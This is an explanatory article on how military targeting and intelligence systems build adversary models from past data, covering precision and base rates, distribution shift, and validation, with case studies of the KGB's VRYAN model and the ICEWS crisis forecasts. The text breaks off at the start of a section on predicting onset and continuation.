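# How military targeting and intelligence systems model an adversary from past data, and how those models are validated

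## What an adversary model is and how it goes out of date

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what or whom to attack and match a weapon, or some other response, to each target. It relies on information about an opponent, such as last year's photographs of a building, logs of telephone calls, and the history of how a government behaved in earlier crises. Much of this information is old by the time anyone acts on it. Armed forces and intelligence services use it to build adversary models. An adversary model is any stored record, statistical classifier or forecast that indicates who or what an opponent is, or what the opponent will do. These models range from a few lines in a database to machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, as older software does.

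All of these models depend on the world still resembling the data they were built from. In war, conditions drift from that data more than in most settings, because people flee, units move, and the opponent has good reason to hide.

### Three kinds of adversary model

The simplest kind of adversary model is a record of a place. A database entry might give the coordinates of a warehouse, describe the building as an ammunition store and list the evidence for that description. The entry is either right or wrong about one building on one date, and involves no statistics.

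A classifier sorts people or objects into categories. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of software that identifies an object as a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data, the past examples from which a machine-learning model derives its patterns. The example appears in the ICRC's observations printed with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Holland Michel contrasts such software with a rule-based tool that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. People can check the range formula by hand, but they can't write one that covers everything that makes a blurred shape a missile. A classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a match.

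A forecast predicts what a group or a state will do, such as invade, revolt or move its forces. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) includes GLIMPS in its list of commercial products. Leidos, the contractor that sells GLIMPS, advertises forecasts up to five years ahead. It says the software mines open sources for links between signs of stress, such as poverty and social tension, and places where instability may follow, but its description gives no accuracy figures.

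In practice, these kinds of model use each other's output. A classifier's match on a satellite image can become a database record, and a forecast can use thousands of such records as input. An early mistake then carries into every product built on it, and by that time nobody may remember that the record began as a guess.

### From intelligence to strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's guide to the targeting procedure shared by the American armed forces, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander may act against. Regional commands keep databases of targets tied to their war plans. An early edition of the Joint Chiefs' target development standards placed the target lists in the Modernized Integrated Database. Analysts usually start from a whole system, such as an air defence network or a fuel industry,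 and work down to the parts whose loss would hurt the adversary most.

Once analysts single out an entity, they open an electronic target folder for it, a set of linked pages holding the intelligence, planning and legal material. The entity is first listed as a nomination for development, and becomes a candidate when its folder meets a quality standard. A validation board then checks whether the candidate serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. A candidate that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

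The air, land and sea components nominate targets from those lists for a particular period, and the commander approves a ranked selection. Planners match weapons to each target, estimate the harm to civilians and assign forces. After the strike, analysts assess the effect, and the target may go through the process again. Staffs also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, which they are supposed to update continuously.

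Before validation, a commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet a candidate target, which means checking what the place actually does and how uncertain that assessment is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and intend it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies and take attention from the difficult cases. This is a sensible use of scarce analysts, but an old entry that looks certain is unlikely to get the extra check, since nothing in its folder marks it as doubtful.

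The sequence above describes deliberate targeting, in which staffs know of a target in advance and plan an attack on it. Dynamic targeting handles targets that are found or become available too late for the current plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The two differ in timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most things that move. Joint doctrine applies the same general standards to both, but a target found during operations may have a much thinner folder when the aircraft releases its weapon. A wrong record is therefore the more obvious danger in deliberate targeting, and a wrong identification in dynamic targeting, though either can occur in both.

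A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, rankings or recommendations. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they were mostly hand-built decision trees. Current ones can be used at nearly every point in the sequence. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) lists three uses: analysing intelligence, generating target recommendations and presenting commanders with ranked courses of action. Militaries value these systems for saving labour as much as for speed. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used one system, Maven Smart System, so that 20 people could do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

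Many of those 2,000 people were presumably moving data around, but some were in a position to notice that something was wrong. In the ICRC report, Holland Michel worries that software can combine several formerly separate judgements into a single output, which the user must approve or reject as a whole. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, makes approval the more likely choice.

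### Error rates and precision

To know how often a classifier errs, testers need to check its outputs against ground truth, which means independently established facts. If an analyst confirms that a man is a fighter by looking at the same phone data the model used, the test measures whether the analyst and the model agree, and both may be wrong.

Suppose testers do have ground truth, and the task is to find fighters in a population. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the population who are fighters. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of fighters whom the model flags, and the miss rate is 1 − *d*. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of non-fighters whom the model wrongly flags. The precision is the share of flagged people who really are fighters. It is the measure that matters most to someone who has been flagged, and none of the other rates gives it alone.

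It follows from counting. In a population of *N* people there are *Np* fighters, and the model flags *Npd* of them. There are *N*(1 − *p*) others, and the model flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those by mistake. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and *N* cancels:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies the formula to an invented city of one million people and a model that detects 90% of fighters.

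| Fighters in the city | False alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 500 (0.05%) | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |

With 1,000 fighters and a false alarm rate of 1%, eleven of every twelve people the model flags are not fighters, because there are 999 non-fighters for every fighter. Raising the detection rate *d* from 90% to 99% only lifts precision from 8.3% to 9.0%. For even half of its flags to be correct, the model would have to flag no more than about one non-fighter in 1,100.

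Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, hides the problem. A model that flagged nobody in this city would be 99.9% accurate. A high precision figure also does not carry over from one place to another. The 90.9% in the last row is for the same model, with the same *d* and *f*, in a population where one person in ten is a fighter. A developer who tests on a sample in which half the people are known fighters will report an even higher precision.

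A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Commanders and lawyers have to decide how many of each error to accept, because data can't settle that question.

### Four ways of going out of date

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. It takes several forms that need different remedies.

The inputs may change, so that the model receives data unlike its training examples and *d* and *f* drift away from their tested values. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrate this in *AI for Military Decision-Making* with software that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. Software trained on images of Houston may not work well in Orenburg, Russia, or Liers, Germany, where the landscape looks quite different. They add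 that software that gauges public mood from one dialect of Arabic is a poor guide to social movements across the Middle East.

The base rate can change while *d* and *f* stay the same. If half of the 1,000 fighters leave the invented city, precision falls from 8.3% to 4.3%. Repeating the original laboratory test would not reveal this drop, because only the population has changed.

The meaning of a sign may also change, so that the same observation no longer supports the same conclusion. This is called concept drift. In the first month of a war, lorries arriving at a depot after midnight may point to ammunition deliveries. By the sixth month, with daylight roads under fire, bakers and aid agencies may drive at midnight too. The images look the same as before, so software that watches for unfamiliar inputs will not raise an alarm. Analysts can detect the change only with fresh ground truth,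 which here means someone finding out what is in the lorries.

A stale record is a database entry that was once true but that nobody updated when the facts changed. For example, an entry may still read "ammunition store" after the army has sold the warehouse to a food wholesaler. To correct it, someone has to check the building again, which depends on knowing how long ago it was last checked. Measuring a model's error rate or retraining the model does not help.

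Real events tend to combine these kinds of change. Probasco and her co-authors write that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020 as the pandemic changed people's habits. New inputs appeared, and old ones no longer indicated the same things.

An adversary may change its behaviour because someone is modelling it. Doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff includes an example, though it tells the story for another purpose. In September 2003 an American-led task force in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan tracked a target until analysts had established what the account calls an "exploitable pattern". An AC-130 gunship attacked on the night of the 16th and killed eight people whom the account describes as enemy personnel. The same evening a drone spotted about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley. Intelligence later indicated that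 fighters in the area had orders to split into teams of two to five to avoid presenting a large target.

The doctrine counts this as evidence of success, and it may well be right. But a model built on data from before the attack would associate fighters with large groups on the move, and the attack gave them a reason to stop moving that way. Two to five men on a mountain path are also much harder to tell from shepherds. The ICRC says more generally that opposing forces will act in deliberately unpredictable and deceptive ways that "quickly render training data obsolete".

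### Validating a model and validating a target

Soldiers and engineers use "validation" to mean different things. Model validation tests whether a model represents the real world well enough for its stated use. Target validation is the military check that a particular target is lawful, correctly identified and still worth striking; in the American procedure, the board and the optional vetting share that work. Neither check can replace the other. A recognition model with an excellent test record can still mark an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, and a model that would fail validation can still put a lawful target on the list. The ICRC adds a legal reason to keep the two checks separate. It says the law requires humans to judge whether a person or object may lawfully be attacked, and that technical indicators cannot replace that judgement.

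Validation is distinct from verification and accreditation. Verification is checking whether developers built the system to its specification. Accreditation is an official decision that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Suppose a contract demands software that finds 90% of the tanks in a given set of desert photographs. Software that does so passes verification. Testing whether it also finds tanks in a snowy forest is part of validation, and deciding whether a brigade may use it there is part of accreditation. If the software is accredited only for the desert and the brigade moves north, both the model and its accreditation are out of date.

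Testers usually validate a predictive model by back-testing, which means building it on earlier data and scoring its predictions on later data it has not seen. The split must follow time order because if testers shuffle ten years of records and hold back a random tenth, the model trains on examples from the same months it is scored on, and the result hides any drift.

Once a model is in use, analysts can estimate its precision by checking the people or buildings it has flagged. They learn almost nothing about its misses, because nobody investigates the cases it did not flag. Its precision can therefore stay respectable even as it gradually misses more of the activity of an opponent who has changed habits. Analysts could estimate the misses by checking a random sample of unflagged cases, but that would divert scarce surveillance to places where the model predicts there is nothing to find.

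In a 2024 CSET paper, Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 literature review which found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. The exceptions include models of how a shell fragments or how two aircraft manoeuvre in a dogfight. They do not include campaign models, which combine physical limits with statistical inference from past wars and with assumptions, but staffs use these models anyway. Probasco and colleagues partly defend this, since an unvalidated model can still help to structure a decision and challenge a commander's assumptions. That defence is fair for a planning aid but much weaker for software that produces a list of people.

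### Why war data are scarce, skewed and hard to label

Data about people are a weaker basis for prediction than data about physical events. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasting. Meteorologists understand the physics well and have vast numbers of measurements from the environment they want to predict, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. People's opinions and intentions follow no physical law, and others can only infer them from what people say and do. The 2024 version of the analysis adds that data from one group may not predict the behaviour of another.

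Training examples are hard to label correctly because much of what the labels describe can't be observed directly. A camera doesn't record whether someone is a "fighter" or has "hostile intent". In most cases an analyst supplied the label from partial evidence, so a model trained on it reproduces the analyst's judgement, including any errors. Simulated data can avoid this problem only where the mechanism is well understood and can be tested, as with missiles, tanks and ships. A simulation of an uprising is instead built on its programmers' beliefs about how uprisings work.

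The available data are skewed. Commanders struggle to track even their own forces accurately, because some units have poor communications while a single sensor elsewhere floods the system with reports. Some opponents avoid collection better than others, so the record over-represents the careless, and some plant false information. A classifier built on the fighters an intelligence service has already identified will flag people who resemble them, and may perform worst against the disciplined fighters who matter most. Social media data are skewed too, since users of one platform differ from users of another and what people post may not match what they think or do. The CSET paper specifically urges scepticism about using online sentiment to predict violent uprisings.

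More data would not remove all the uncertainty. In their 2024 paper, Probasco and colleagues point out that enough tosses of a fair coin make it nearly certain that the chance of heads is one half, yet the next toss is as uncertain as ever. They compare an enemy's next move to an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. This affects how software should present its results. They prefer a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with certain indicators to a bare "90% chance of an uprising". The wording about past cases is more honest because it lets the reader ask whether those cases resemble this one and how many there were, since 90% could mean only nine out of ten.

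There are often not many more than that. There are millions of news reports and social media posts, but at most hundreds of the uprisings that a model should predict from them. States' most valuable weapons tend to be rare, and states conceal them. The CSET paper concludes that where observations are this scarce, traditional intelligence analysis, with its richer sense of context, is worth more than AI. This is a judgement rather than a measured comparison, and human analysts work from the same thin record. But an analyst can at least reason about an event that has never happened, whereas a model has no examples of it to train on and back-testing has no cases to score.

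## The KGB's VRYAN model of an American first strike

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began using a computer model to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack, an event with no precedent. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most public knowledge of it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the president on intelligence. The US government released the review in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it never saw the individual data elements. The redactions hide who described the model to American intelligence.

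### How the index worked

According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure changes in the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political strength between two sides. Western technological advances were making this balance harder to assess. The KGB told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance without a computer, and the Politburo approved.

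The database held 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee sent classified figures on the state budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The software continually recalculated the balance, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

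The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it:

index = 100 × (Soviet power / American power)

| Index | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The value that the model had calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

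If the index fell below 40, KGB and military leaders would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the Board also writes that the model apparently had no connection to operational plans, and found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the results. The threat of attack may therefore have been one source's expectation of what the leaders would do.

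The index always sets American power at 100, so it can fall even when Soviet power has not declined. If the index starts at 60 and American power grows by a third while Soviet power stays the same, it drops to 45. The index also doesn't show which part of the balance has changed. A fall in currency reserves could lower it as much as a loss of missiles, although only the loss of missiles would directly reduce the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

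VRYAN measured relative power and assumed that decisive superiority might incline the United States to attack. The measurement may have been roughly right. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. An American president planning a first strike would still have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in retaliation. The KGB's analysts had adopted their assumption about American behavior before they entered any data, and data on subjects such as Soviet coal and American bombers could not show whether it was true.

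### What the Second World War contributed

The elements reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. The Board doesn't list them or trace the model's design to the German surprise attack of June 1941. The memory of 1941 is clearer in statements by the people who received the warnings. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, wrote in 1982 that surprise had played a certain role in the last war and had since become a factor "of the greatest strategic importance". In 1984 General Sergei Akhromeyev, then first deputy defence minister, reportedly compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the German invasion.

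The memory of 1941 may also have shaped the KGB's separate list of warning signs. The evidence comes from *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German and Soviet papers that Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published with three commentaries. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, suggests as one possible explanation that the KGB institute behind the list had little experience of warning intelligence and relied on the lessons of 1941. Some signs, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle, matched the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war.

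These lessons fitted the 1980s badly. The war with Germany lasted nearly four years, long enough to turn labour and raw materials into weapons. By 1983 Soviet satellites and radars could give about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, which was too little time to do the same. The United States also did not need to fill its oil tanks or cold stores before attacking. Fischer points out that a third of American strategic forces were always on alert and the rest could be ready at short notice. He calls the framework anachronistic. This is an example of concept drift, because signs that might have preceded an invasion in 1941 had little to do with how a war would start four decades later.

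The fear of surprise was more reasonable. The Board describes Soviet bombers that needed hours or days to prepare and a missile submarine force that mostly sat in port. In late 1983 NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes. By the official American figure, the missile could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners put its range at 2,500 km. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, adds that US Navy aircraft flew a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the spring of 1983.

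The 1941 invasion was a fair reminder that an attack can catch a state unprepared, but it gave little help in judging whether the United States wanted to attack. Soviet leaders had other evidence about American intentions. Fischer cites a Politburo meeting in May 1983 at which the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said he thought the Americans wouldn't dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason, and that their allies also opposed a first strike. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told the East Germans that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, though he said he might be wrong. Nobody outside the KGB knows whether the 40,000 elements included judgements like these.

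### Operation RYAN and its reports

Operation RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a worldwide intelligence collection effort that Andropov launched in 1981. The Board uses the name VRYAN for both the operation and the computer model. The model tracked the balance of power as it shifted over years, while the officers working on RYAN looked for signs that Western leaders had decided on war. Moscow expected that decision to come seven to ten days before an attack.

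In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station and others a directive with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, including an estimate of the blood held in blood banks. Other requests covered slaughterhouses, the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of rare paintings. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new. A catalogue from the mid-1980s listed 292 indicators, and in 1986 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, claimed to cover 226 of them.

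In his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, Nate Jones argues that the full catalogue of indicators looks more rational than the programme's reputation suggests. For example, RYAN's watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Fischer is more critical. Neither the KGB nor the Stasi appears to have ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, so there was no rule for combining signs as different as a moved painting and a moved warhead.

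Incentives within the KGB also distorted the reporting. Much of the evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. By 1984 most of his colleagues doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent what headquarters had asked for. Moscow singled out one report, about a local campaign for blood donors, for praise. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it as "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. KGB stations did not usually name their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more.

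It isn't clear how much of this reached the computer. The Board writes that even innocuous items from public sources entered "the data base", without specifying which one. Gordievsky described a large computer model in the Ministry of Defence that assigned numbers and weights to the correlation of forces. But the East German papers also mention trouble with software, and Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, doubted that Soviet computing plans would ever be carried out. If the station reports did feed VRYAN, part of its input reflected the KGB's own fears, though the economic figures from the State Planning Committee would not have had that particular fault.

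### Why nobody could validate the forecast

No state had ever launched a nuclear first strike on a nuclear-armed opponent, so the KGB could not back-test the model or measure how often it would detect an attack. The threshold of 40 can only have been a judgement, because a threshold of 30 or 50 would have fitted the record equally well.

The years without an attack offered little information about the risk of one. By 1983 the Soviet Union had gone 38 years since the first atomic bombs without a nuclear attack. If the chance of an attack was the same every year, *q*, then the chance of 38 years without one was (1 − *q*)³⁸, which is still 5% when *q* is about 7.6%. The record was therefore consistent with both a yearly risk of several per cent and a risk close to zero.

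American conduct gives some evidence against the KGB's assumption. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power, or at the end of the 1980s, when Soviet power was crumbling. A KGB analyst in 1983 had only the first example, and could have answered that the early American arsenal was small and that Ronald Reagan might act differently from Harry Truman.

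The KGB could, however, have measured false alarms. Every ordinary fortnight was a test case with a known answer, so analysts could have counted how often blood drives and military exercises occurred when no attack followed. Fischer finds in the documents only a fleeting reference to the possibility of false conclusions, and no sign that the two services ever fully dealt with it. Suppose one fortnight in 10,000 really does precede an attack, and a checklist catches every such fortnight but also gives a false alarm in one ordinary fortnight in 100, or about once every four years. The formula for precision gives

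0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

These numbers are invented, but they show that about 99 out of 100 attack warnings from even an unusually good checklist would be false.

Acting on a VRYAN warning would have compromised the evidence needed to judge whether it was correct. If Soviet forces had struck first, nobody could have established whether an American attack was coming. If they had raised their readiness and no attack had followed, the KGB could have claimed that its warning had deterred the United States.

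American analysts also made an untested forecast. In two national estimates in 1984, they stated a strong belief that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised the estimates' certainty, given how little anyone in Washington knew about how the Kremlin made decisions. It also found that when analysts had no information on a Soviet unit, they assumed the unit had not raised its readiness.

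The Board recommended setting out several explanations and weighting each by its rough probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 this method would have favoured caution even if analysts thought Soviet fear unlikely, because dismissing a real fear as propaganda could lead to provocative exercises, while the opposite mistake would do little harm. The method would have helped Moscow less, because ignoring a real attack and starting a war over a false alarm would both have been catastrophic. Its decision would still have depended on a probability that nobody could estimate.

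### The dispute over 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which they practiced releasing nuclear weapons. This time they used new procedures and simulated a rise from normal readiness to general alert. The Board reports an unusual Soviet response, in which air units flew only intelligence missions for a week and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but it found it hard to gauge how worried they were, and American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

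Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Bernd Schaefer notes in his introduction for Schaefer and colleagues that some consider it the most dangerous of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others see much less drama in it. The National Security Archive rejects the label "non crisis" and publishes documents showing that fear of war reached the Politburo. However, it too reports no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

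Soviet witnesses were divided as well. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces, recalled going on combat alert knowing that NATO was holding an exercise, although he could not fully exclude a strike. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military strategist, remembered frightening situations but no sense of immediate threat in the General Staff, and suspected the KGB of exaggerating what it didn't understand. Akhromeyev, who, according to the Board, called war "imminent" in 1984, told an interviewer in 1990 that he had felt no immediate threat, though he had believed the United States might one day start a war. The testimony is better evidence of a real fear of war in the years ahead than of a belief that an attack would come that week.

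The model's role in this is poorly documented. No public source gives its index for November 1983, and the 1984 figure of 45 was still above the critical threshold. A 1988 American intelligence estimate called it possible that VRYAN's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. The Board suspects that a numerical answer appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it admits that the model's influence on the Politburo is unclear. The new missiles, Andropov's failing health and a military doctrine that favoured striking first would have made 1983 tense even without the model.

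Accounts also differ on when the alarm ended. The Board, relying partly on Gordievsky, dates the loss of urgency to mid-1984, after more than two years without the expected attack. Fischer objects that Gordievsky no longer saw the relevant cables and that the KGB was then expanding the operation, with a new division of 300 posts, 50 of them already filled. Both accounts may be right, since the KGB could hire more people for RYAN while its officers stopped believing in it. The KGB's monthly reports on signs of a sudden nuclear attack continued until at least April 1989, and one from September 1987 covered NATO's elimination of its own missiles.

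## Crisis forecasting with ICEWS and ViEWS

The KGB had no past first strikes to test VRYAN against, but forecasters can test models of civil war and rebellion against past cases, because such conflicts break out somewhere in most years and researchers record them. ICEWS and ViEWS have both produced forecasts that outsiders can compare with what happened next.

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) began in 2007 at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The Office of Naval Research later took over the funding, according to *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics. In *Major U.S. Forecasting Projects* (2013), political scientist Philip Schrodt puts the budget at $35 million for 2007 to 2011 and calls ICEWS the largest quantitative study of conflict since the 1970s. His software became the basis for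 the ICEWS coding program. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS) is an academic project, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) launched its latest forecasting competition in 2023.

### From news reports to monthly numbers

The inputs and outcomes in ICEWS come largely from event data, which are records of who did what to whom, and when. *Tensor State Space-based Dynamic Multilayer Network Modeling* (2025) lists four fields in each record: source country, target country, event type and time. For events inside one country, the source and target are groups such as the government, political parties, armed opposition or civilians.

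If a newspaper prints "Police fired tear gas at marchers on Tuesday", the coding program finds the verb phrase "fired tear gas at" in its dictionary and assigns it to a category of hostile acts. It then matches "police" to the government and "marchers" to civilians, and adds the date. Schrodt's program, TABARI, has about 15,000 verb phrases and more than 30,000 names of actors, and codes around 5,000 events a second because it analyses only part of each sentence's grammar. In the first phase of ICEWS, the software processed the first four sentences of 8 million stories and produced about 3 million events.

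Many of these records are wrong. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) reports that a successor program that analyzes grammar more fully raised the share of correctly coded events from 50% to over 70% in informal checks. Human coders reach about 80% at best.

Researchers then count the events for each country and month. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) sorts them into verbal cooperation, verbal conflict (such as threats), material cooperation and material conflict (such as blockades). Random coding errors partly cancel out in a monthly count, but errors in the same direction do not. Schrodt notes that foreign reporters favour major events and major cities, "or cities with 5-star hotels". The counts may therefore include few events from a war in remote villages.

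Changes in news coverage can also cause a distribution shift. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) describes exponential growth in the number of stories as one of the main problems with machine-coded events. If newspapers publish twice as many stories about a country, the count of hostile events may double even if the country is no more violent than before. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of hostile events by the month's total, and the ICEWS team's own correction seems to have worked for the years from 2001. As of 2014, project members had evaluated the ICEWS event data internally, but nobody had published an evaluation.

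### How ICEWS combined its models

ICEWS forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crisis and international crisis. Rebellion meant organised opposition seeking autonomy or independence, and insurgency meant organised opposition trying to overthrow the central government. Ward and his colleagues at Duke University built a separate statistical model for each of the five categories.

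Their rebellion model uses monthly counts of hostile statements that the government and its opponents made about each other three months earlier. It adds slower facts such as income per head, limits on the executive's power and rebellions in neighbouring countries. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score *s* and converts the score to a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

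Some weights depend on how many ethnic groups the state excludes from power. In the published estimates, one more hostile government statement raises the odds of rebellion by about 19% where the state excludes one or two groups, and has almost no effect where it excludes none.

To estimate the risk of any crisis at all, the team combined the five probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*₅:

probability of any crisis = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

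If each of the five types of crisis has a 25% probability, the combined probability of at least one is 76%. This calculation assumes that the five are independent, but an insurgency and a domestic crisis often have the same causes. If all five always occurred together, the correct figure would be 25%. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the combined figure predicts too many crises, but point out that it rarely misses one.

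ICEWS also combined different models' forecasts of the same crisis. Lockheed Martin, the contractor, reports in its product description *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* that it used both statistical models and agent-based ones, which simulate many individual actors following set rules. The simplest way to merge forecasts is a weighted average. If one model gives 10% and another 40%, and the first gets three times the weight because of its record on past cases, the joint forecast is 17.5%. According to a DARPA chart in Schrodt's lecture, the combined system forecast better than any single model. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes, but models that all depend on the same news reports will share some.

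### Back-testing in Asia and the Pacific

ICEWS was tested on 29 countries in US Pacific Command's region, from Madagascar to Japan. Each had more than 500,000 people, and together they held about half the world's population. Schrodt's *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data* gives the aim as 70–80% accuracy at 6 to 24 months' notice. In the first phase, Lockheed Martin's team beat DARPA's targets for rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence and an index of intensity. The reported successes do not include domestic or international crises.

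Ward's team fitted its later models to monthly data from 2001 to 2008 and apparently tested them on 2009 and 2010. It used two scores. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen crisis month a higher probability than a randomly chosen month without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a crisis occurred and 0 if not, and lower is better.

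| Outcome | AUC, training years | AUC, test years | Brier score, test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Insurgency | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Ethnic violence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Domestic crisis | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| International crisis | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

These scores are high and barely drop from the training years to the test years. But the team had seen the test years while choosing its models, and could keep adjusting them until they did well on both sets. Ward and his colleagues call this "second-order over-fitting". To avoid it, they trained the insurgency model on 2001 to 2010 and scored it on January to March 2011, using data that arrived after they had finished the model.

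The model gave the Philippines a 99.6% chance of insurgency and India 48.7%, ranking them above every other country, and they were the only two where the project recorded one. The probabilities were less useful, since Bangladesh (48.1%) and Laos (47.3%) were almost level with India. The probabilities for all countries add up to about three expected insurgencies, against two observed. Both were long-running Maoist campaigns already well known from the news. No new insurgency began in those three months, so the test couldn't show whether the model would have predicted one.

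The ground truth could also be wrong. The data contained one insurgency event in Cambodia, which the researchers think was a miscoded border clash with Thai troops. The project derived both its inputs and its outcomes from coded news, so a coding error could affect both a forecast and the outcome used to check it.

### When 95% accuracy gives no warning

An invented region of ten countries, followed for ten months, gives 100 country-months. Nine countries stay at peace, and the tenth is in crisis from month 4 through month 8, so 95 of the 100 country-months are peaceful. The table compares two simple rules with an invented warning model.

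| Method | Accuracy | Crisis months caught | False alarms | First month of the crisis caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict peace | 95% | 0 of 5 | 0 | No |
| Predict the same as last month | 98% | 4 of 5 | 1 | No |
| Invented warning model | 94% | 5 of 5 | 6 | Yes |

The first rule is 95% accurate but detects no crisis. The second, a persistence rule, misses month 4, catches the next four months and gives a false alarm in month 9. It needs only last month's news, so a forecasting system is worth paying for only if it adds something to what this rule provides. The warning model has the lowest accuracy of the three, but it is the only one that would have provided new information.

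The same problem occurs in real systems. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy, in *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, studied 25 countries in which crises occurred in about 6% of half-month periods. Their model was usually more than 90% accurate, but predicting no crisis every time would have been about 94% accurate. They concluded that the model's precision and detection rate were too low for practical use. Another way to remove the advantage of always predicting peace is to test on equal numbers of crisis and non-crisis cases, where guessing scores 50%. A summary in Parus Analytics' *Forecasting Papers* reports that one such test on the ICEWS outcomes gave 60–70% accuracy six months ahead, even on the data used to fit the model.

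### Predicting onset and predicting continuation

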